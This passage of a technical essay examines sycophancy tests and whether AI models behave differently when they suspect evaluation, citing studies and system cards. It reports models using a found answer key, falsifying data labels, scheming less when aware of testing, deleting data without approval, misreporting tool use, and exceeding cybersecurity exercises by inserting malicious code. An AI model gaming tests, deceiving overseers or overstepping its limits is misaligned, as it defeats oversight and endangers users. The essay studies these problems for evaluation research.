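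Finally, Bayes' rule applies to how confident the model should be in B, which may differ from how often it should choose B. A model that assigns B a 73% probability and has to name one letter should name B every time. A tester who measures confidence by answer frequency can therefore mistake a sensible choice for an excessive shift.

### Three possible requirements

A specification could forbid any shift, any shift beyond the Bayesian one, or any shift caused by a cue that carries no evidence.

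| Requirement | What the tester must know |
|---|---|
| No shift at all | How to change the user's opinion without changing the question or the evidence |
| No shift beyond the Bayesian one | The model's initial confidence, how reliable such users are on such questions, and how much their information overlaps with the model's |
| No shift from cues that carry no evidence | Which cues carry no evidence |

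Forbidding all shifts is the easiest requirement to test, and it works well when the user's view has no bearing on the answer. An author's pride in an essay, for example, is weak evidence of its quality. The Bayesian requirement is the best in principle, but the tester rarely has figures for how reliable the user is. A surgeon, for example, may be right 95% of the time about surgery and 50% of the time about tax law, and the model may not know that the user is a surgeon.

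The third requirement can be applied without estimating reliability, but someone must still judge whether each cue is evidence. "I'd be so happy if it were B" is clearly not evidence for B. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, also treat "I believe the answer is B" as a cue without valid evidence. On the Bayesian view, it is evidence whenever users do better than chance. A tester could make the remark uninformative by choosing the letter at random, but the model would not have that information and could only rely on what such remarks usually indicate.

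Following a source with a good record can be reasonable even when the source turns out to be wrong. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, therefore judge a shift by the support available when the model answers. They use Bayes' rule as an ideal standard but do not claim to know the correct shift in ordinary conversations.

A model that never changes its answer satisfies all three requirements, so each needs a companion test of whether the model changes its answer when it should.

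### Bayesian measurements

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, avoid having to know how reliable the user is by comparing the user with a stranger. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation will end, in three versions of a prompt. One contains no opinion, one says that a named third party expects the outcome, and one says "I believe" it will happen. The part of the shift that is specific to the user is

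log[p_user / (1 − p_user)] − log[p_third / (1 − p_third)],

where p_user and p_third are the model's estimates in the last two versions.

This difference averaged 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.62 for the small Llama 3.2 3B. Shifts of that size would raise 40% to about 42% and 55%, respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, the third party's opinion produced a shift of 0.32 and the change to "I believe" added only 0.08, so most of the movement didn't depend on the opinion being the user's own.

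The comparison measures how much a model favours the user, which is not quite the same as whether it shifts its answer too much. A model that believed everyone equally would score zero even if it was too easily swayed, and a model would look sycophantic if it gave users more weight than a stranger because they knew more.

Atwell and colleagues' second measure follows Bayes' rule more closely. They ask the model for its initial probability of an outcome, and for how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. They then calculate from these what the model's final estimate should be, and measure how far the user's opinion moves the actual estimate away from it. The calculation leaves out the user's opinion, so this measure treats the opinion as not itself evidence.

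The result can also make a sycophantic model look better than it is. Suppose a model's own figures imply 70% but it gives 60%. If the user's opinion pushes it to 70%, its error disappears, although it still has not weighed the evidence properly. Atwell and colleagues consistently found that when models had moved too little in response to the evidence, the user's opinion usually brought them closer to the calculated figure.

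Shapira and colleagues tested more recent models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. Sometimes the prompt gave the source's record, such as the percentage of previous questions it had got right. The higher the percentage, the more often the models followed the source. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

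These results suggest that models treat opinions partly as evidence instead of simply trying to please the user. In another experiment, the models were about equally likely to follow the user's false belief whether they expected the user or only a private grader to see the answer. However, both prompts said the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have removed any reason to please the user.

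### Asking and telling

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), studied how the form of a user's message affects sycophancy. The researchers wrote 40 yes/no questions on debatable topics and turned each into ten messages that were not questions. For example, "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" became "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta". Other versions added "I believe" or "I am convinced", attributed the view to "the user", or reversed the view.

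GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all 440 messages. Two grading models then scored each response from 0 to 3 on each of five features, including flattery and excessive agreement, for a maximum total of 15. Responses to questions scored close to zero, while responses to the other messages scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points if the percentage refers to the full scale. Scores also rose with the user's certainty, and were higher for messages with "I believe" than for those with "the user believes".

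The gap between questions and statements may exaggerate the change in the models' behaviour. A question makes no claim, so a grader who sees the prompt may be less likely to call the same response excessive agreement. This is less of a problem when comparing "I believe" with "I am convinced", because both assert something. But a higher score for "I am convinced" is not necessarily a mistake, since people who are convinced may be right more often.

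Dubois and colleagues also had a separate model turn statements into questions before the responding model saw them. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The method resembles the quarantine used against prompt injection, because the responding model cannot be swayed by a conviction it never sees. But it also cannot use that conviction as evidence. AISI's summary of the study, *Ask Don't Tell*, cautions that the prompts were synthetic, each conversation had a single turn, and the topics had no clear factual answer.

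### What tests with only wrong suggestions miss

Many sycophancy tests take questions that a model can answer, suggest a wrong option and count how often the model adopts it. Suppose two models each follow 10% of wrong suggestions, but the first follows 10% of correct ones and the second follows 90%. They get the same score, although the second is much better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. A model can even score well by ruling out whatever the user proposes, because the user is always wrong in these tests.

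Gupta and colleagues measure two rates. *Harmful-cue following* is the share of initially correct answers that the model changes to a wrong option suggested by a cue. *Helpful-cue following* is the share of initially wrong answers that the model changes to the correct option when a cue suggests it. They found that consistency training lowers both rates.

*SycEval* counts a changed answer as sycophancy whether the model moves toward the correct answer or away from it. It reports sycophancy in 58.2% of cases, but in about three quarters of those (43.5% of all cases), the model changed a wrong answer to a correct one. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this gives the same label to yielding under pressure and accepting a valid correction. Correctness alone can't separate the two, because a model may reach the right answer by giving in to a user who offered no reason.

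*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) uses 600 multiple-choice items to test separately whether a model accepts correct suggestions and whether it resists incorrect ones. The user expresses doubt, appeals to authority or suggests an answer, which may be right or wrong. Across seven widely used assistants, Sinha found that a model's willingness to change its answers did not by itself mean that it changed the right ones.

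Ignoring a correct suggestion may do little harm if the model can work out the answer itself. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 wrong and valid hints for 500 mathematics problems. With a method that checked the reasoning, the model followed none of the wrong hints but rejected 12% of the valid ones. With four other methods, it accepted every valid hint but followed 8% to 11% of the wrong ones. The method that checked the reasoning still had the highest accuracy, 90.5% compared with 84% to 86%, because the model solved the problem again after rejecting a hint. Solving the problem again would not help if the hint were a fact that only the user knows.

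### Does less sycophancy mean more stubbornness?

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways that four small open models change their answers. *Unsupported yielding* is giving up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one and asks "Are you sure?" *Rational updating* is correcting a wrong answer after receiving a note with relevant evidence. The table shows averages over four sets of questions, before any training against sycophancy.

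| Model | Unsupported yielding | Rational updating, reference note | Rational updating, same note as the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The models often gave in to a user who gave no evidence, but they were less likely to accept good evidence when it came from the user. A single score for deference to users would hide this combination.

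Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. Yielding fell in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set, but in nine of those 12 at least one measure of rational updating also fell. Some of these losses were small. The largest was for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of claims to verify, where updating fell by 49 to 54 percentage points and yielding by 33. The conflict is not inevitable, since training on both goals together improved both in nine of the 16 combinations.

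Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and a credible source's in 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 78% and 98%. Half of these suggestions corrected wrong answers. Opus 5 would look far better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also adopted few suggestions from experts and textbooks. Part of the gap may come from confidence, since a model that is more confident in its answer should change it less often, whoever makes the suggestion. But confidence cannot explain why instructing a single model not to defer to the user also made it less likely to follow credible sources.

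An experiment on two small models suggests why. Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 of a model's billions of weights that supported sycophantic answers and set them to zero. The model yielded to users less often, but it also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. Its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

The trade-off between reducing sycophancy and preserving self-correction may be smaller when models have time to think. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a model cannot finish its reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction. When the model has room to reason, sycophancy and self-correction become separable, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. A test that requires a single-letter answer may therefore make the trade-off look worse than it is in ordinary use.

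Whether a user's challenge does more good than harm also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is its initial accuracy, c the share of correct answers it abandons and k the share of wrong answers it corrects, its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)k − ac.

Suppose that when users challenge a model's answers, it abandons 10% of its correct ones and corrects 50% of its wrong ones. Challenges would then raise an initial accuracy of 80% to 82%, but lower an initial accuracy of 90% to 86%.

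## Should a model behave the same when it is being tested?

All of the sycophancy scores above come from tests. They reliably indicate how models treat ordinary users only if the models behave the same way outside tests, and recent models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. Invariance here requires that a model's conduct not change with signs that someone is testing it.

Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* for a model's ability to recognise a test, whether or not the model acts on it. A model may recognise a test without saying so, and even if it does say so, it may not act any differently. It breaks the requirement only if its behaviour changes.

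In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was being tested, and said so, while answering questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the model noticed that the questions were unusually specific, guessed that they came from BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it. Its score on those questions is a poor guide to how well it would research a question for a user, since ordinary questions have no answer key.

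A model can also recognize a test without saying so. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on reading models' internal activity, which found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a software-engineering benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic did not measure whether the model also behaved differently, so these figures are evidence only of recognition.

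A model can also break the requirement without recognising that it is being tested. If exam-style formatting makes it more careful, it will behave differently in tests than in use, even if nothing in the model represents the idea of a test.

### What an average score hides

The evaluation differential defined earlier, ED = P_T − P_D, is the score for some behaviour in tests minus the score in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that a score averaged over both kinds of context cannot reveal the differential. They use only two imaginary models and an equal mix of contexts in their proof.

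| | Score in tests | Score in use | Average score | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A model's average score across tests and use can't show how much its behaviour differs between them, however many runs are averaged, because different-sized differences can produce the same average. Reporting the two scores separately would show the difference, but an ordinary benchmark only measures behaviour in tests, and a 5% misbehaviour rate there is compatible with any rate in use.

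Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how much this can matter. A developer wants to show that a model schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues aims its users did not give it, in no more than 10% of real cases. The model schemes in 5% of test runs, which looks safe. But suppose other evidence indicates a differential of −20 percentage points, because the model suppresses scheming when it recognises a test. Then

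P_D = P_T − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%.

The model passes the test and exceeds the limit in use.

Knowing only the sign of the differential can be useful. If a model misbehaves more often in a test than in ordinary use, the differential is positive and the test rate is an upper bound on the rate in use. Testers often design adversarial tests to provoke more misbehaviour than ordinary use does, but a model that recognises the test and behaves well can make the differential negative.

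Vishwarupe and colleagues also define a normalised differential, which divides ED by the typical spread of the scores (their pooled standard deviation, plus a small constant). This makes it easier to compare behaviours measured on different scales, but it can make rare behaviours look unimportant. If a model leaks passwords in 0.1% of test runs and 1% of real ones, leaks are ten times as common in real use, but the normalised differential is only about −0.12, which would count as negligible by the usual conventions for effect sizes.

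A simple model shows where a differential can come from. Suppose that tests and use differ only in how often the AI model suspects a test. Let a_T be the share of test runs in which it does and a_D the share of real ones. Let r_s be its misbehaviour rate when it suspects a test and r_n the rate when it doesn't. Then

P_T = a_T r_s + (1 − a_T) r_n and P_D = a_D r_s + (1 − a_D) r_n,

and subtracting one from the other gives

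ED = (a_T − a_D)(r_s − r_n).

The difference between a model's behavior in testing and in deployment is zero if the model suspects a test equally often in both, or if its suspicion doesn't affect its behavior. Testers can try to equalize suspicion by making tests more realistic, and developers can try to train models to behave the same whether or not they suspect a test.

### Approximating ordinary use

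To test for sycophancy, a tester can write one prompt with the user's opinion and another without it. A tester can't write such a pair to check whether a model behaves the same when it is being tested, because every prompt the tester sends is part of a test, even a word-for-word copy of a real user's message. The tester can only approximate the deployment half of the pair. Records of real use exist only after release, and they contain different tasks from the tests, so any difference in the model's behavior could come from the tasks rather than the testing.

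Vishwarupe and colleagues propose several checks on the approximation. Independent raters try to tell the test-like prompts from the use-like ones. If they do no better than chance, that is reassuring but not conclusive, since a model may notice features that people miss. The auditor also builds several versions of ordinary use, in case the result depends on one questionable choice, and then removes suspected signs of a test one at a time to see which of them affect the model's behavior. Some tasks, such as competition problems, exist only as tests, so there is no ordinary use to imitate and the differential remains unknown.

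Starting from real conversations can make the approximation closer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a conversation between a user and an earlier model, remove identifying details and cut it off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next response. Because a real user wrote the messages, they contain no signs left by a test author.

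Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each complete transcript and classified it as a test or real use. Automated monitors searched the acting model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was in a test and for *metagaming*. Metagaming is OpenAI's term for reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside the scenario.

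| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classified the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model's reasoning showed metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

On all three measures, the rate in simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations. The detector relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

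The acting model may not have suspected a test every time, even though the detector identified nearly all the tests. The detector had the whole transcript and was asked a direct question, while the acting model was working on a task. Counting only the suspicions that the model wrote down misses any it left unstated, so the true rate of suspicion probably lies between the written rate and the detector's rate.

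A low rate of suspicion is useful only if the simulation also predicts real behaviour. Williams and colleagues tested this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, and analysed earlier releases retrospectively. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts also covered, the simulations were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

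However, the simulation was only about as accurate overall as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, because many rates had barely changed. The simulation gave the better forecast in 11 of the 20 categories. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

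Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments, not from using conversations with an older model. Williams and colleagues showed this by having GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the simulator, so that the only mismatch left was in the software. They estimate that if the simulator had reproduced the environment perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

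The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents, whose next step depends on what their tools return. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. When that model had little to work from, a judge comparing a real and a simulated run mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. Giving the model access to the original run, the right version of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

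Even a perfect simulator would miss very rare events. As Williams and colleagues point out, a million simulated conversations are unlikely to include a failure that happens once in ten million. Past conversations also contain few of the situations in which a powerful model could do the most damage, so testers still have to invent some tasks.

### Suspicion caused by the task

An invented task can look suspicious even in a perfectly realistic setting. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task itself from suspicion caused by its environment, such as the simulated user and the tools' responses. For example, an agent inside an AI company that is asked to help make its own successor less inclined to protect itself may suspect a test no matter who asks. If a tool returns an implausible list of files, however, the agent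 has reason for suspicion only because the simulation is bad.

The distinction matters because a real deployment would have no fake tools. Suspicion caused by the test environment would disappear, and any good behaviour that depended on it might disappear too. But a model given the same strange task in real use would be just as suspicious as in the test, so the test could still predict its behaviour. In the formula above, suspicion caused by the task raises a_T and a_D equally and leaves the differential unchanged.

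This argument holds only if the same tasks arise in tests and in use. A model given a task that companies do not yet give to models may be right to infer that it is being tested. Later models could be less likely to infer this once such work becomes routine and they learn about it from their training data. Old test results might then no longer be a good guide to how models behave in use.

Souly and colleagues separated the two causes experimentally. They collected real sessions in which UK AI Security Institute staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then summarised the tasks and reran them in a simulator. When shown a simulated session and a real one, most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulation. The best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. So the simulation was hard to recognise when the task was ordinary.

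The same simulator was much less convincing when the task gave a model an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Models still found these sessions more test-like than real ones. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, and the Opus preview did so in 12.7%. With reasoning, the rates were 36.3% and 17.1%. None of the four models ever sabotaged the research, but Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might do it only when confident that nobody would catch it.

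Making such scenarios more realistic is possible but difficult. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used a second copy of the tested model as a critic. At each step, the simulator drafted several messages or tool responses, the critic suggested how to make them more like real use, and the tested model received the most convincing version. The table shows how often the tested model judged a complete simulated session more realistic than a real transcript, and how a combined misbehaviour score changed.

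| Model | Ordinary simulation | With the critic | Misbehaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

These percentages are far from the 50% that would indicate perfect imitation. Part of the gap probably comes from the tasks, because the real transcripts were ordinary public chats and the simulated ones were attempts to provoke misbehaviour. Souly and colleagues, who held the task fixed, got results close to chance, though with older models.

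The critic changed much more than the signs of a test, so the two versions of a scenario are not a counterfactual pair, and the last column does not isolate the effect of believing that the situation is real. Harmful requests tended to be explicit in the ordinary simulations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them. In the more realistic ones, the harm was part of routine work or built up gradually, and the model went along more often. GPT-5.5 had misbehaved in the ordinary simulations mostly by taking drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic versions no longer contained the situations that prompted those steps.

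### Changing what the model believes

A cleaner experiment would change only the model's belief about whether it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, came close to this in their work on scheming by intervening on the model's reasoning about its situation. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, suppressing reasoning about evaluation made covert behaviour more common, and introducing such reasoning made it less common.

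This is stronger evidence than a correlation between suspicion and good behaviour. A scenario that offers a blatant opportunity to cheat might arouse suspicion and also be easy to refuse, even if the suspicion had no effect on the refusal. Here the scenario stayed the same and the conduct changed, so the model was violating invariance. (A thought about testing might also remind a model of its rules. Inserting a reminder of the rules that does not mention a test would separate these explanations.)

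The result makes OpenAI's training against scheming harder to interpret. The training reduced covert behaviour in tests, but it also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising tests more often. The experiment cannot measure how much of the improvement would persist in real use, because even with the model's suspicion removed, a test differs from real use in other ways.

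Editing a model's written reasoning does not affect any awareness of being tested that the model leaves unwritten. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a more direct approach, in which Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity and then studied the effect of suppressing it. Such experiments also need a control, because the suppressed activity may serve several purposes. For example, the weights that Shapira and colleagues set to zero supported both sycophancy and the acceptance of sound corrections. Suppressing unrelated activity to the same degree would indicate how much of a change in behavior comes from disturbing the model in general.

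### Low misbehaviour and high suspicion

Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (October 2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had low deception rates partly because it recognized it was being tested. Anthropic still considered its safety assessment sound, but called the finding an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic. Anthropic later found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors did.

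OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo faced the same difficulty with Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

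The simple model of suspicion introduced earlier shows how wide the uncertainty is. Suppose the worst, that Astra falsified data only when it did not suspect a test. Its misbehaviour rate without suspicion would then be

r_n = P_T / (1 − a_T).

If Astra suspected a test in half of the runs, that rate would be 0.34%, still about a hundredth of its predecessor's. If it suspected a test in 99% of the runs but usually didn't mention it, the rate would be 17%. We therefore can't determine the rate from how often Astra wrote down its suspicion alone. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that Astra's true awareness may be higher than its stated awareness because it puts less into words than earlier models. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

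OpenAI also ran a deployment simulation, using 54,218 coding tasks from its employees. Astra's actions received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, and GPT-5.6 Sol's received 73. Astra mentioned a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% when a mixture of models originally did the tasks. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Stated suspicion therefore does not explain Astra's advantage over its predecessor, but suspicion that it did not voice might.

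The difference between 9.6% and 0.76% makes this simulation look less realistic than the one for GPT-5.2. That earlier awareness check was also easier, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. OpenAI gives more weight to a direct comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. But Astra may detect things that GPT-5.6 Sol misses, and Astra's own suspicion could affect its behavior.

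OpenAI uses the narrower term *oversight gaming* to count only the cases that threaten a test's validity. In these cases, the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to show. A monitor identifies them by reading the chain of thought. OpenAI acknowledges that this is an interpretation and does not establish that the reasoning caused the behavior. Testing that would require changing or removing the reasoning and running the model again.

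### When a difference is legitimate

Some differences between a model's behavior in tests and in use are harmless. A security researcher may break into a practice server but not into a hospital's, and an AI agent can reasonably follow the same rule. Its behavior should depend on whether it has permission and whether anyone could be hurt, but not on whether someone is assessing it. In the terms used earlier, permission and harm are permitted dependences, and assessment is the excluded factor.

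Most tests affect no real person, so in practice it is hard to tell whether a model is responding to being tested or to the lack of real consequences. An agent that attacks simulated servers but would never attack real ones will have a positive differential for attacks, because it attacks more in tests than in use. A scheming model behaves well in tests and worse in use, so its differential will be negative. Requiring a differential of zero would count both as failures, though only the scheming model is more dangerous than its test result suggests.

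The UK AI Security Institute encountered this problem with Astra. It gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise, in some cases inventing identities and trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it went beyond the exercise in 2 of 500 runs. All of these systems were simulated, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that they might be, sometimes after spotting a real flaw in the simulation. The institute noted that the results would be much weaker evidence of real danger if Astra attacked only targets it correctly believed to be simulated.

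A model can also be wrong about whether it is being tested. The institute added that, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests made it more uncertain.

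Even an accurate detector of tests would often be wrong if most of its work were real. Take a model that recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5.38% of real conversations for tests, close to the rates for the GPT-5.2 detector. If 1% of all its conversations are tests, the probability that a conversation it flags really is one is

(0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.0538) ≈ 0.16.

About 84% of the conversations the model judged to be tests would involve real users, so if it relaxed its standards in those conversations, it would mostly affect real people.

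A specification can require the agent to treat a situation as a test only when a trusted source confirms that it is one. The agent may then attack a server that the developer's instructions identify as a practice target, but if it only infers that the server is fake, it should act as though the server were real. This rule also protects against prompt injection, since an attacker can easily add a sentence to a web page claiming that everything on it is a simulation.

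## When is the requirement coherent for a learned system?

Counterfactual invariance makes sense as a requirement for a learned system only under five conditions. If they fail, even a precise requirement may be impossible to meet without losing useful behaviour, too weak to guarantee good behaviour, or impossible to test directly.

### Something relevant must remain

An invariant system has to base its output on whatever stays the same when the excluded factor changes. Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost all causal models whose variables each have a finite number of values, a predictor is invariant only if it ignores every variable that the factor affects, directly or indirectly. If the factor affects every variable, only constant predictors are invariant.

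An example adapted from their paper has three variables: a person's group Z, a test result X, and a prediction made from X alone. Suppose X = 2Z + N, where N is a hidden ability that is 0 or 1 and does not depend on Z.

| Hidden ability N | Test result if Z = 0 | Test result if Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

Invariance requires the same prediction for results 0 and 2, and the same prediction for results 1 and 3. A predictor that outputs whether the result is even or odd satisfies this and reveals the person's ability, even though the group affects the test result.

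Now suppose that for one in a hundred people who score 0 in the first group, the result in the other group would have been 3 instead of 2. The prediction for 0 must then also equal the prediction for 3. Since 0 already has to match 2, and 3 has to match 1, this rare exception forces all four predictions to be the same, which rules out every informative predictor.

"Almost all" means that if someone picked the probabilities in the causal model at random, the chance of getting a model like the one in the table would be zero. To prove this, Fawkes and Evans take any predictor that uses a variable affected by the factor. The probability that its output stays the same when the factor changes is a polynomial in the model's probabilities. A polynomial equals 1 either everywhere or on a set with zero volume. This one doesn't equal 1 everywhere, because in some models the factor switches the affected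 variable between two values that give different predictions. There are finitely many predictors, so the set of models where any of these polynomials equals 1 also has zero volume.

The result covers only discrete variables and assumes that the factor is not one of the predictor's inputs. Silva points out that a predictor may use affected features to infer background causes that the factor does not affect, as the insurer did when it subtracted the influence of a driver's group from the choice of car colour. In the table, a predictor given both X and Z can calculate X − 2Z and recover N exactly. But this works only if the equation holds for everyone, and the one person in a hundred would again get two different predictions.

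"Almost all" is also a poor guide when a person has designed the separation, as when a tester changes only the name on a résumé. This narrower intervention usually leaves the system plenty of information to use.

Another way out is to allow a tolerance. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, propose a version with two allowances, ε for the size of a change and δ for how often a larger change may occur. For a person with features x and attribute a, and every other attribute value a′, it requires

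P(|f(X(a), a) − f(X(a′), a′)| ≤ ε | x, a) ≥ 1 − δ.

The even-or-odd predictor satisfies this with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, despite the exceptions. *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* (2024) uses a limit on the size of the change as its working definition of counterfactual fairness.

Permitting some dependence can also help, but only if the decision can still use informative inputs that the prohibited paths don't affect. In the college simulation described earlier, Nilforoshan and colleagues also tried a path-specific requirement that lets race affect admission through academic preparation but not through unequal access to test coaching. The best policy was still a lottery, because the committee saw only race and test scores, and the prohibited path ran through the scores.

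The information that remains must also be relevant to the decision. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider adding applicants' ages to the data, assuming that race does not affect age. The requirement would then no longer limit the college to a lottery, but the college could select only by age.

### The right output must not need the factor

Even if an invariant system has some information it can use, it may have to ignore other information it needs. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a way to check for this conflict. They say a policy, or decision rule, responds to a variable if changing that variable would change the decision in at least one possible situation. The variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it.

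Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their imagined population, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and that quality affects university grades. Gender affects none of these. The predictor sees each applicant's gender and high school, and its objective is accuracy.

To find possible response incentives, we draw these causes as arrows, including an arrow to the prediction from everything the predictor sees. We then delete the arrow to the prediction from any observation that adds no information about the objective once the others are known. If a chain of arrows still leads from a variable to the prediction, a response incentive on that variable is possible. Here the arrow from gender is deleted, but a chain still leads from race through high school to the prediction.

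Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair if and only if the protected attribute has a response incentive. The university could therefore have an optimal predictor that does not respond to gender, but if race has a response incentive, any optimal predictor will treat some applicants differently because of race. Hiding race from the predictor would not help, because race still influences the prediction through the applicant's school. In this example, race adds no information beyond what the school already provides.

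Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the predictor's access to the high school. This eliminates the response incentive but leaves gender as the only input. Gender carries no information about grades, so the predictor does best by predicting the same grade for everyone, and the university has met one condition by violating the other.

Veitch and colleagues describe a similar drawback in predicting which product reviews readers will find helpful. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which makes it more helpful. A predictor that is invariant to the reviewer's sentiment must ignore the extra detail that enthusiasm produced, even if detail is useful on every website. Invariance doesn't have this drawback if positive reviews and helpful votes merely share a cause, as in the earlier example of book buyers.

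A requirement can still be meaningful when there is a response incentive. A society may prefer fair decisions to the most accurate ones, and a university can deliberately accept worse predictions. But the university should know that it is giving up accuracy, and that training a system only for accuracy will push it away from the requirement.

Sometimes the designer wants the system to respond. Everitt and colleagues mention a shutdown button, which an AI system should have an incentive to obey. A user's opinion can also have a response incentive if it is good enough evidence to change the best answer, and an email that reports a real approval can have one too.

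The result also depends on the objective. Suppose a user's opinion carries no information about the correct answer, but the system's objective is the user's approval. An optimal system may then have to change its answer to suit the opinion, although a truthful answer would not depend on it. In that case the objective needs to change, and the invariance requirement can stay.

The method requires knowing the causal diagram, and the diagram can show that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. The theorems also cover only a single decision by a single agent, so they don't apply when an attacker rewrites an email after seeing the agent's defences, because the attacker is a second decision-maker. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) offers a framework for extending the analysis to several agents and decisions, but does not complete that extension.

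### There must be a separate standard of correctness

An invariant system can be useless, like the model that chose B for every question. Silva notes that even a predictor that flips a coin is counterfactually fair. A medical assistant that recommended the same dangerous dose to everyone would also be invariant to the patient's race.

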